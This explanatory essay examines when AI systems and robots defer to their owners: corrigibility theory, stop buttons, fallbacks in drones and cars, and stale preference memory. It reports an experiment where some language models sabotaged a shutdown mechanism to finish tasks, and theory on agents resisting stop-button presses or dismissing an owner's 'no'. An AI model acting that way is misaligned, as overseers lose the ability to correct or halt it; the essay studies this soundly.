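Strict rankings work badly when the consequences of an action are uncertain. If "do not kill" comes first, a robot may never drive to fetch coffee, since every drive has some chance of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues reply that an order to shut down is much clearer and its consequences are easier to plan for. But when their robot chooses, it already knows whether the person wants it off, so their model doesn't include attempts by the robot to stop her from giving the order. If the ranking also covered future orders, it would run into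 a problem Soares and colleagues had raised, which is that a machine that protects its stop button above all else could use huge resources checking and rechecking that the button works.

Designers also have to build the ranking into the robot. If the robot instead learned its ranking from choices that didn't record whether the owner had asked it to stop, it would prefer whichever outcome was more common in the data.

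### Leaving gaps in the machine's preferences

Thornley (2025) proposes agents with *incomplete* preferences, which means for some pairs of outcomes, they neither prefer one nor rank the two as equal. Such an agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It might prefer making two cups of coffee before a noon shutdown to making one, but have no preference between a noon shutdown and a one o'clock shutdown.

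Such a gap is different from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between the two shutdown times would choose the later one if it came with a small reward, whereas an agent with a gap may still have no preference, so small rewards needn't give it a reason to delay. The proposal responds to a dilemma Thornley proved earlier. An agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, one that prefers it pressed will try to cause one, and an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

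As with indifference, an agent with no reason to delay its shutdown also has no reason, from these preferences alone, to repair a broken shutdown button. Engineers would have to add a motive to repair it without recreating a preference about when the agent stops. They would also have to train the gaps into a real system and check that they persist in new situations.

People's preferences may have gaps too. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently on different days, which makes her look error-prone to the machine. In their model, a machine with no uncertainty then never defers to her. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" restores the earlier results. But when no option is clearly better than the others, the machine remains undecided and does nothing.

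### Can changing preferences rescue the argument?

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) covers a debate between Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky about fully updated deference. Russell argued that the machine should start with a broad prior and act cautiously while it learns. He said it would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. Even if they had excluded the exactly right goal, one that delivered 99.9% of the achievable value would probably serve people far better than their own unaided efforts. He added that staying on to observe is an action, so the machine should ask permission to do it unless it already knows what people will decide.

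Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when it expects no further evidence worth collecting, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks any learning rule people can currently write down would end up far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that they disagree mainly about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Asking permission doesn't settle this. In the desk example, staying on scores higher than being switched off under both of the robot's theories, so a robot that allows for human error can dismiss her "no" as a mistake.

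Supporters of basing deference on uncertainty can also argue that if people's preferences keep changing, the machine never finishes learning them and always has some reason to defer. Carey's model and the example with three theories both assume fixed preferences.

As a rough test using the made-up drift figures, suppose the robot gets one fresh judgement a day, with the same scatter of 1.8 minutes as before, while drift adds a variance of 0.05 per day. The variance of its estimate levels off at about 0.43 just before each new judgement, rather than falling to zero. Waiting for a rational owner's approval then gains about one second if the robot expects clearing a pile to save 1 minute, and about 18 millionths of a second if it expects to save 3 minutes.

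The result is worse when the owner sometimes gives the wrong order. With β at 1 minute and an expected benefit of 1 minute, the robot should obey a "stop" only if its variance is above 2. The variance stays well below that while the daily judgements continue. The real desk robot would obey in this case because it has learned nothing for eight months, and better information would remove that reason.

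Drift in the owner's preferences weakens the argument for avoiding the switch, because she always knows what she wants now, while the robot has to keep relearning it. In the desk example, if this relearning took more than 2 points off the last option, the robot would again let her switch it off. But the designers would have to include drift in the robot's model, since a robot that assumed her preferences were fixed would not account for the relearning. Neth also worries that a machine may have an incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

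Drift in a person's preferences keeps the model somewhat uncertain, but it doesn't ensure that the model is uncertain enough to defer, or uncertain about the thing it has wrong. A stop button that works however certain the model is avoids this problem, though it also works when someone presses it by mistake. Its designers still have to decide who may use it, because some people, such as a toddler alone in a driverless car, should not be able to.

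### Developers' norms and the law

Anthropic takes a similar view in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine the ability of the people responsible for it to correct, retrain or shut it down, though Claude may say that it disagrees. Anthropic wants this priority not to depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgement. Its advice on when Claude should ask for confirmation is closer to the value-of-information view. On long tasks, Claude should avoid needless waiting, but the best time to pause and ask is usually just before a destructive action.

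The September 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires models to work within an agreed scope that covers when they must pause for clarification or approval. Models may not adopt the goal of avoiding shutdown for themselves.

Written norms don't guarantee obedience. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that a shutdown was coming. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably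 stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, including through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This requirement doesn't depend on how confident the system is. It doesn't apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, so designers have to work out what it means for each system.

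## The case for a safe state instead of a question

The owner may be away when the robot finds the pile, with nobody at home to answer a question or press a stop button. Safety engineers design for this case first. They decide in advance on a *fallback*, which is what the machine does by itself when it can't carry on as planned and no person has taken over. The machine may still ask somebody, but its safety doesn't depend on getting an answer.

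*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system rescued a pilot who could not respond. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. The student did not respond. At about the time of the third call, the automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force had begun installing the system less than two years earlier.

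### Instructions that expire

Robots already stop when a signal they depend on is too old. The simplest device is a *watchdog*, a timer that the main program has to keep resetting. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and cuts the motors or restarts the program. With a *command time-out*, the robot stops following its last command if no new one arrives within a set time.

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a widely used collection of open-source robot software. Its manual *diff_drive_controller* describes a component that turns speed commands into wheel movements. By default, the component stops the robot once a command is 0.5 seconds old, so a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels about half a metre on an old command before it starts to brake. The component can use the time stamp on each command to work out its age, and according to a ROS change log, it replaces a command that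 is too old with a speed of zero.

Not every robot has this protection. The user prinho (2013) asked on a ROS forum why a robot kept moving forward after the commands stopped. The reply was that a time-out is common and good for safety, but that each component's designer decides whether to include one.

Drones need a longer sequence because they can't simply stop in the air with their motors off. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for an open-source autopilot, describes what happens when a drone loses contact with the pilot's remote control:

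1. A timer runs from the last command received. Until it expires, the drone keeps flying on that command, so the manual says the time-out "must be kept short". COEX's *Failsafe configuration*, the manual for a drone kit, recommends 0.5 seconds. At 15 metres per second, the drone covers 7.5 metres in that time.
2. The drone then holds its position, hovering or circling, for a number of seconds that the operator has set. The link may come back, or the operator may notice and override the fallback.
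3. If neither happens, the drone does what the operator chose before take-off, such as landing or returning to its starting point.

The operator can set the hold to zero, or lengthen it for long flights so that a brief gap in the signal doesn't end the flight.

PX4 also lets operators switch this response off for missions, in which the drone follows a stored route. A stored route doesn't go out of date in half a second the way the position of a control stick does. So even for drones, how quickly an instruction expires depends on the kind of instruction.

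The autopilot checks both the age and the accuracy of its position information. The age check triggers when too much time has passed since a sensor last directly measured position or speed. The accuracy check, for hovering aircraft, triggers when the estimated position error exceeds a threshold. Unlike the accuracy check, the age check still works if the autopilot underestimates its error.

### Three ways to stop a machine

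Stopping can itself be done well or badly. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for robot arms:

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine cuts the power at once | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off | Off |
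| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop | On |

Schneider Electric describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop and says that a machine's function and a risk assessment determine which stop categories the machine needs. According to ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, a page from a robot manual, each joint of a robot arm may brake as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path. ABB's IRC5 controller, described in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, does this by stopping the arm with its motors and cutting their power after about one second. wenglor's *Stop Category* says that machines may use categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but not category 2, presumably because a motor that still has power could move again.

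If the household robot is holding a full mug over the desk, a category 0 stop might spill tea on the notes. A category 1 stop would be gentler, and after a category 2 stop the robot could put the mug down. The choice matters even more for a drone. PX4's kill switch stops every motor immediately, so a drone in flight starts to fall. A drone needs power to reach a safe state, so its designers have to reserve enough battery for the landing.

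### Taking over while there is still time

A time-out responds only after something has gone missing, which can be too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it is certain to, because it would need about 125 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s².

The *Simplex* design deals with this by switching controllers early. A complex controller that nobody has been able to verify normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified safety controller stays in reserve. A decision module chooses between them. *S3A* (2012) describes the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics.

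*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out the rule for switching. A state is *admissible* if it satisfies every safety limit. It is *recoverable* if the safety controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. The car near the wall is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while the state is still recoverable, with a margin for how far the machine could move before the next check.

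For a robot heading towards a wall, this margin is easy to calculate. Let d be its distance from the wall, v its speed, a the most it can accelerate and b how hard it can brake. The decision module checks every Δt seconds. It can leave the complex controller in charge until the next check if

d ≥ v Δt + ½ a Δt² + (v + a Δt)² / (2b)

The first two terms are the furthest the robot could travel before the next check. The last term is the braking distance from the highest speed it could have reached by then. With v = 1 m/s, a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, the robot needs about 0.41 metres. Braking immediately would take 0.25 metres, so the margin is about 0.16 metres.

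This condition doesn't depend on how the main controller works or how confident it is. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major advantage because engineers can retrain the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. They think engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, and they warn that the safety mechanism's guarantees fail if the real machine behaves very differently from the engineers' model, for example if the brakes are weaker than b.

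The mechanism also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the protection is lost if an operating system fault crashes the safety controller or the decision module. *S3A* describes a version that puts both on a separate chip from the complex controller. Carey argues for a small, verifiable stop module for the same reason.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, used Simplex to protect a robot whose controller had learned by copying demonstrations (behavioural cloning). In simulation and on a real robot following a path, the design kept the robot safe, even when the researchers introduced faults. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time between control steps.

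Much of their work goes into locating the boundary of the recoverable region. If engineers draw it too wide, the switch comes too late, and if they draw it too narrow, the safety controller takes over unnecessarily and the robot loses much of the benefit of its better controller. Jäger and colleagues widen the usable region by calculating it for the robot's current conditions and by choosing among several safety controllers.

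The PX4 drone autopilot uses a simpler version of the same idea. By default, it flies the drone home when it estimates that the battery has just enough charge for the return flight. If it waited for the battery to run out, the drone could no longer get back.

### Who performs the fallback in an automated car

Standard J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person is responsible for the fallback and must be ready to take over when the car signals. At level 4, the car still drives only under certain conditions, but it performs the fallback itself and doesn't need anyone to respond. A taxi with nobody at the wheel must be able to do this. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) examines a robotaxi that had no driver and no continuous remote supervision.

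The fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, a name that promises more than its definition does. Koopman explains that J3016 means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, which may not be the least risky condition available. (The crash he examines became worse because the car tried to reach such a condition with a pedestrian trapped underneath it.)

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

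The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns these roles into a timed procedure. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. *alks heavy duty vehicles* (2022), a web page from the company Plaut, calls the regulation the first binding international one for level 3 driving automation.

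The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it has a better fallback, one in which it can change lanes.

When the system can't continue, the procedure is as follows:

1. The car issues a *transition demand*, which tells the driver to take over, using a light and a sound or vibration. For an unexpected problem, such as missing lane markings, it does this on detecting the problem. For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, it must ask early enough that it could still stop before the event if the driver never responded.
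2. The car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it mustn't normally stop. Within 4 seconds, it has to make the demand more insistent, with a vibration if the car is moving.
3. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.
4. The car switches on its hazard lights and comes to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². It should stop in the least risky place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, or otherwise in its own lane.
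5. The system switches off. The car can't move away without manual input, and the driver can't use the system again until the next time the engine starts.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4.0 m/s², for a total of 524 metres in about 19 seconds. The distance could be longer, because 10 seconds is the shortest permitted wait and the car may brake more gently. It could be shorter if the car slows down while it waits. At the original limit of 60 km/h, the same calculation gives about 201 metres.

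The regulation also limits how old the evidence that the driver is available can be. At least two kinds of sign, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, must have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If they haven't, the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand. Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h, each stage takes the full time allowed, and the car then waits the minimum 10 seconds. It would stop about 64 seconds and 2.1 kilometres after the last adequate signs that the driver was available.

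A driver who merely takes hold of the wheel during the car's demand to take over regains control only if the car confirms that the driver is paying attention.

### What a robot's time-out protects against

Robots do stop when their information is too old, but this time-out addresses a different problem from the one an old preference record creates. These practices therefore give the strong rule less support than they seem to.

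When a wheeled robot's last command is a second old, the robot may still be moving with nobody in control of it. Chen and colleagues count such real-time coupling among their five physical constraints. The time-out protects against loss of control over a physical process, which usually causes harm within seconds. The robot at the desk has full control of itself and can stop, put the papers down or carry them back. Its old record only makes its goal doubtful, which isn't urgent unless the next action is hard to reverse.

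Engineers can choose a command time-out by dividing the distance they will let a robot travel without control by its speed. Half a metre at 1 metre per second gives 0.5 seconds, which is the ROS default. To set a time limit for a record of preferences, they would need to know how quickly the owner's wishes change and how large a change matters. Eight months is about 21 million seconds, or 42 million times the ROS default, but that ratio doesn't measure how outdated the robot's record is.

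Silence also means something different in the two cases. A remote control sends commands continually, so a gap of half a second suggests that something has broken. An owner who hasn't mentioned her desk for eight months may be happy with it. Having the robot ask her a short question every month, and act cautiously if she doesn't answer, would help little, because a missed answer would show that she was busy or away, which is weak evidence that she had changed her mind.

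The twelve choices are more like a drone's stored route than the position of its control stick. PX4 can continue a mission after losing the pilot's signal, while other triggers still respond to high wind, a low battery or a crossed boundary. Robot practice therefore supports a fallback based on changed circumstances more strongly than one based only on the age of the information. The arrival of handwritten sheets is such a change for the desk robot, but the robot needs some way to detect it.

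### What carries over to preference models

Designers can also choose a fallback in advance for preferences. For the desk, it might be to leave unfamiliar papers where they are, tidy something else and tell the owner later. She can agree to this while setting up the robot, when she isn't on a call. The robot then doesn't have to work out the least harmful response using the same model that is now in doubt. As with stop categories, the fallback should fit what the robot is doing. If the robot hasn't touched a pile, it should leave it there, but if it is already carrying the papers to the bin, it should first put them back.

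The trigger can also be outside the learned model. A separate program can check how old the last judgement is and whether an action is on a list of those that need confirmation. Neither check depends on the 85% estimate, which ignores handwriting. A fixed trigger will sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily, as a narrow Simplex boundary does. Little is lost if the fallback affects only one pile, but a fallback that sends the robot back to its dock would leave the rest of the house untidy.

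It would also be useful to limit how long the robot waits for an answer before it carries out the fallback. Regulation 157's rule for planned events offers a good way to set the deadline. Suppose the robot has already put the notes in the recycling bin, the lorry comes at 7 a.m., and taking them out again needs ten minutes. The robot can ask the evening before, when the owner is likely to be free, but if she hasn't replied by 6.50 it has to start taking them out. It shouldn't treat her silence as permission. The robot should then leave the notes alone until she has said what to do with them, just as the car needs manual input before it moves off.

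### What does not carry over

A stopped car can't drive into anything, so its designers can see why slowing down usually helps without knowing the passenger's tastes, though they may be wrong about where it should stop. With preferences, whether a state is safe depends partly on what the owner wants, which the robot doesn't know. If she wants the desk clear before a client arrives at noon, leaving the pile there all day would be a mistake. Designers can instead choose a reversible state, such as leaving the pile for her to clear herself, but they can't know that she will be content with it.

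Preference models also lack a measurable boundary. The Simplex calculation uses distance, speed and braking, which sensors can measure and engineers can test, but no sensor measures how close an action is to something the owner would regret. The machine might not find out afterwards whether the owner regretted it, either. Chen and colleagues also list unverifiable outcomes as a constraint, and only 3 of their 64 benchmarks explicitly tested whether a system could check the result of its actions.

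Some physical boundaries are still worth guarding. The robot can detect whether the notes are still in the house, and when the lorry comes, without estimating what the notes are worth. A simple monitor could stop any paper from leaving without the owner's approval, however high the preference model's confidence. This would prevent the permanent loss of the notes, but the robot could still shuffle them, which could be nearly as bad if the owner hadn't numbered the pages.

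## Whether old preference data are wrong data

Deferring because the owner's twelve answers are eight months old makes sense only if preferences often change within eight months and the time since the last answer is a good sign of whether they have changed. It could be a poor sign even if preferences change often, because people may change what they want mainly when they move house or start a new job.

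A record can also go out of date without anyone changing their mind. Son and colleagues list several causes of preference drift, including new information, social influence and changes in who gives the answers. A chatbot fitted to thousands of people's choices can become outdated because different people now use it.

### How much changes in a month

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, looked for changes in a large set of social media records. The set contains more than a million events for 200 users, such as likes, saves, long views and skipped posts, all from a 30-day window. The researchers tracked how each user's activity in each category of interest rose or fell, and sorted 1,554 sustained trajectories into four patterns:

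| Pattern | Share | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced | 77% | Kept coming back to the category |
| Diminishing | 13% | Engaged with it at first, then less and less |
| Emerging | 8% | Developed a new interest |
| Bursty | 1% | Showed a single or short-lived spike of interest |

Most of these interests lasted the month, but they are some way from the preferences of a woman with a desk.

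The 200 users are artificial. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the records of about ten people with similar interests and draws users from the pool. If one of the ten lost interest in gardening while another took it up, the pooled record could look steady. Drawing users from the pool could also produce a change that no real person went through.

The records also measure attention more than preference. Only about 5% of the signals are explicit ones, such as likes. Someone may watch fewer cooking videos but like cooking as much as before, perhaps because the app stopped offering them. Interest can also fade without reversing. The robot is wrong about the flyers only if its owner now wants to keep them, not if she merely cares less about a clear desk.

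The largest gap is between 30 days and eight months. Leaving out the emerging and bursty patterns, about 14% of interests faded during the month, which is compatible with very different survival rates over eight months. If every interest had the same chance of fading each month, only about 29% would survive that long. If the 14% were passing fads and all the others were permanent, 86% would survive.

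Asking the same person the same question twice is a more direct test. The experiments on moral choices did this, but the participants were judging dilemmas, and their inconsistency on the difficult ones looks more like indecision than drift. None of this evidence comes from following anyone's household preferences for eight months.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how the accuracy of AI assistants varied with the age of the earliest evidence for a preference. Accuracy was lowest at intermediate ages and higher for both very recent and very old evidence. The dip probably has more to do with how language models handle the middle of a long record than with the users. The researchers suggest that accuracy was higher for the oldest evidence because an interest that appears early has more time to be confirmed later. A robot that measures age should therefore count from when a preference was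 last confirmed, not from when it first appeared.

### What agents do with expired preferences

Even if few preferences change, an agent can do a lot of damage by acting on the ones that did. Jiang and colleagues tested this with short-term interests, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car, and asked related questions after the interest had ended. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest in 25.7% of cases when it worked from a written summary of the user. With Mem0, a commercial memory product that looks up stored facts by relevance, it did so in 51.4%. A finished cruise is still relevant to a question about holidays, so a search by relevance will find it. (The researchers chose cases in which an interest had expired, so these rates don't show how often interests expire.)

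An old record can be worse than no record. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports scripted simulations, without a language model, in which the right answers reversed partway through. During the full reversal of users' preferences, an agent that kept every memory in use succeeded on 13.8% of tasks, while an agent with no memory succeeded on 83.7%.

The second figure is so high presumably because fresh feedback from the current session determined the right answer, and an agent with no memory had nothing to distract it from that feedback. The desk robot has no fresh feedback, so it would be guessing if it ignored its record. In a second simulation, which is closer to the robot's situation, the agent had to choose a software tool, and the tool that worked changed without any visible sign. During the reversal, the agent that kept everything succeeded on 21.0% of tasks and the one with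 no memory on 30.9%, so the old record still did harm, but discarding it didn't help much.

The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose is to stop using a memory once events contradict it. Their system files each memory under a subject and counts the later observations that support it, s, and those that conflict with it, f. It estimates the chance that the memory still holds as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

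and withdraws the memory in either of two situations: when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or when the memory's recent success rate falls below 34%, given at least three recent outcomes. In the tool simulation, this raised success during the reversal to 95.0%.

The check on recent outcomes matters most for a long record. A memory with twelve supporting observations, such as the robot's belief about flyers, would need 30 contradictions to bring q below 0.3. If the recent window holds only three outcomes, two contradictions are enough.

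Stale records explain only part of what goes wrong, however. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, and adds, drops or changes some of these between tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.503 when it could read a user's whole history and 0.454 when it had to keep its own notes. When given each user's true preferences for the task, the DeepSeek and Claude models still averaged only 52.7 and 51.2 out of 100, because they often failed to apply a preference even when they had the correct one.

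### Keeping a withdrawn preference on record

Deleting outdated preferences also has risks. A user who loves spicy food may tell an assistant to stop suggesting it. She still loves it, but she no longer allows the assistant to use that preference. If the assistant only deletes the entry, it may infer the same preference again from her old orders.

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing each belief about the user with three labels. The evidence label lists the observations behind the belief, the scope label lists the situations it applies to, and the status label marks it as active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted at the user's request. The robot's record might read: "prefers a clear desk; evidence: twelve comparisons, eight months ago; scope: flyers, envelopes and printouts; status: active". The scope label would do more than the date to protect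 the handwritten notes, because it doesn't include them.

On VitaBench 2.0, agents that used these records scored 0.329 on average with one language model and 0.357 with another. Agents that used the full history instead scored 0.338 and 0.312, so the short records did about as well in the first case and better in the second. The labels seem to contribute only a little. Removing them lowered accuracy by 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points on a separate test of personalised question answering. Training the system to pick out the beliefs that matter for the current request made a much larger difference. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system still makes errors with retracted preferences.

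Scores like these may also be a poor measure of whether an agent can recognise an outdated preference. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined four existing memory benchmarks, including earlier PersonaMem tests. In 47.4% to 66.1% of all cases, the system answered wrongly after failing to find the evidence it needed, while only 5.8% to 13.7% were wrong answers despite finding that evidence. A system can therefore score well mainly by searching well. The paper's own benchmark includes questions on which an agent must choose between a user's current preference and one that she has since updated or reversed.

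### Discounting an old answer or doubting it

A designer who expects drift can build it into the preference model. Son and colleagues discount older choices by a constant factor γ per time step, so a choice made at step t has a weight of γ^(T − t − 1) at the present step, T. With γ = 0.95, which they used in several tests, the weight halves about every 13.5 steps. The effect for the desk depends on the length of a step. With weekly steps, a comparison from eight months ago keeps about 17% of its weight, but with daily steps it keeps about four millionths.

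To choose γ well, the designer needs to know how much preferences move. The method's main theorem sets

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

where d is the number of weights in the model and B is a known limit on how far those weights have moved in total. In one of the paper's simulations, the model had 8 weights, and they moved a total distance of about 3.14 over 100 steps. The formula then gives γ ≈ 0.94, so a comparison loses half its weight in about 11 steps. If the weights had moved only a quarter as far, the half-life would be about 22 steps. The formula turns a known rate of drift into a discount, but it can't tell a designer how fast a particular owner is drifting.

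Son and colleagues had this information because they created the drift themselves. In one test, they gradually replaced American survey answers with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Their method predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for the standard methods. In a second test, they switched abruptly from one source of preferences to another and set γ using the date of the switch, which nobody would know in the owner's case. But an imperfect γ may not matter much. In the simulation with 8 weights, final accuracy was about the same for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9, and in a test without drift the method did as well as the standard one.

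Discounting changes the model's estimate, but the robot also needs a measure of that estimate's uncertainty to decide whether to ask a question. In the mathematical analysis by Son and colleagues, discounting increases the uncertainty about older choices, but a language model trained this way doesn't output that uncertainty.

A *time-varying Gaussian process* does report it. This kind of model describes each unknown value with a bell curve, and assumes that the owner's preference today is correlated with her preference at an earlier date. The correlation, ρ, is 1 for an answer she has just given and shrinks towards 0 as the answer ages. Suppose the robot once knew for certain that clearing paper was worth v minutes to her. Before that, its estimate was 0 with a standard deviation of s. Its present belief is then

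estimate = ρ × v, standard deviation = s × √(1 − ρ²)

As the answer ages, the estimate slowly returns to 0 and the standard deviation to s, their values before the robot had any information. The simpler variance formula used earlier also increases the uncertainty but leaves the estimate unchanged.

In an invented example, let v be 3 minutes, s be 2 minutes, and ρ be 0.5 after eight months. The formula for the gain from asking a rational owner gives:

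| How the model treats the old answer | Estimate | Standard deviation | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the estimate only | 1.5 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Adds doubt only | 3 minutes | 1.73 minutes | 1.8 seconds |
| Does both, as the Gaussian process does | 1.5 minutes | 1.73 minutes | 11 seconds |

If a question takes six seconds of the owner's time, only the robot with the Gaussian process should ask. The robot that only lowers its estimate never asks, however old the owner's last answer is, because its model has no uncertainty that a new answer could reduce. The choice between the other two models again depends on facts about people. The Gaussian process suits someone whose tastes tend to return to a typical level, while the simpler formula suits someone whose tastes drift with no typical level.

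### Asking by the clock or asking after a change

All these models act as a kind of clock, making the robot less certain as time passes. A designer could also use a plain clock trigger, which has the robot ask once a set time has passed since a preference was last confirmed. A change trigger instead has the robot ask when the owner's behaviour or circumstances no longer match the record.

The two triggers fail in different situations. Suppose the clock is set to six months:

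| Situation | Clock trigger | Change trigger |
|---|---|---|
| It is eight months since she answered, nothing has changed, and there are flyers on the desk | Asks needlessly | Rightly doesn't ask |
| It is eight months since she answered, and handwritten notes appear | Asks | Asks, if the robot notices the handwriting |
| It is eight months since she answered, and she has quietly begun to collect flyers | Asks | Wrongly doesn't ask |
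| She answered last month, but has since taken flyers back out of the bin | Wrongly doesn't ask | Asks |

Asking on a fixed schedule works even when the robot has no feedback, but the schedule has to balance needless questions against delay in noticing changes. Suppose a preference changes at random, on average once every three years. If the robot asks every eight months, about one question in five will reveal a change, and the robot will act on the old preference for about four months after each change. Asking every month cuts the delay to about two weeks, but then only one question in 37 reveals a change.

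Some preferences come with an end date. An interest in cruise cabins ends with the cruise, and a wish to keep notes spread out may end with a deadline. If the robot records that date, it can time its question to the person much more accurately than if it asks when the data reach an arbitrary age.

In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, responding to change worked far better than responding to age. During the reversal, an agent that preferred its most recent memories had a success rate near 21%, about as bad as one that kept everything. The system that withdrew contradicted memories reached 95.0%. But this simulation favours the change trigger, because the agent learns after every task whether it succeeded. The desk robot might clear flyers for months without learning that its owner minds.

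A trigger that relies on contradictions also works only after something has gone wrong. The 95.0% success rate over the reversal's 40 tasks means about two failures, mostly just after the change. Two failures hardly matter with flyers, but if one involves the only copy of a manuscript, the robot learns of the change too late.

The robot must also connect each observation with the right preference. When Zhou and colleagues gave their system the wrong subject 20% of the time, its success during the reversal fell to 77.7%. In a home, many departures from the record don't reflect a change in preference. An owner who keeps one flyer for a friend hasn't changed her mind about flyers, and a gift she chooses for someone else is weak evidence of her own taste.

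A robot that watches for changed circumstances can ask before it does harm. One of the invented users in the VitaBench tests avoids spicy food because of a stomach condition. An assistant that stores this reason along with the preference can watch for the condition to clear up and then ask again. It still has to notice the change, and the tested agents were poor at this. Chen and colleagues report that Claude models averaged 46.0 on ordinary personalisation tasks but only 27.4 on tasks in which they had to recognise that information was missing and then ask the user or look for it.

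Each trigger covers some of the other's failures, so a designer could use both. In everyday matters, the robot could respond only to changes. For actions that are hard to undo, it could also use a time limit, because waiting for a contradiction is too risky.

### Data that would settle the matter

Researchers could measure how quickly old answers go wrong by giving the same people the same practical choices at random intervals over a year or more. They would also need to repeat some questions on the same day, because people don't always answer consistently even when nothing has changed. Suppose same-day answers agree 90% of the time and answers eight months apart agree 80% of the time. If people have settled preferences and the inconsistency is random, 12.5% of preferences have reversed, because 0.9 × 87.5% + 0.1 × 12.5% = 80%. The 20% disagreement rate overstates the change because it includes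 random inconsistency.

The researchers should also record events such as house moves, new jobs, illnesses and deadlines. If disagreement rises steadily over time even among people who had no such events, the age of the data is a useful warning in itself, and a trigger based on time makes sense. If most of the disagreement follows events, the robot should watch for those instead. The answer will probably differ between kinds of preference, so a result for films or food wouldn't show how long an answer about paperwork stays valid.

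Finally, the study should measure how often a change in preferences would reverse the machine's decision, since a weaker preference for clear desks wouldn't affect what the robot should do with flyers. If answers given eight months apart disagreed no more often than answers given on the same day, the robot could ignore the age of its twelve comparisons, and its only reason to ask about the pile would be the handwriting.

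## Whether a model can tell that its data are thin

The robot must detect that the handwritten sheets are new before it can ask about them for that reason. Its preference model does not distinguish them, since it predicts 85% for both flyers and notes. Engineers can add a detector, which is a second calculation that estimates how far to trust the model's prediction. The main kinds compare several models, measure how much a case differs from past cases, use a language model's stated confidence, or set a threshold using cases with known answers.

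### Models that disagree

An *ensemble* is a group of models that engineers fit to the same data in slightly different ways. The models should agree where there is enough data to determine the answer, but they extrapolate differently where the data are thin. A wide spread in their predictions is therefore a reason to ask the person.

Whether this works at the desk depends on how the engineer makes the models differ. A common method is to train each model on a random resample of the record, in which some comparisons appear twice and others not at all. But the owner's twelve answers are all the same, so every resample is the same too, and the models all predict 85% for the notes.

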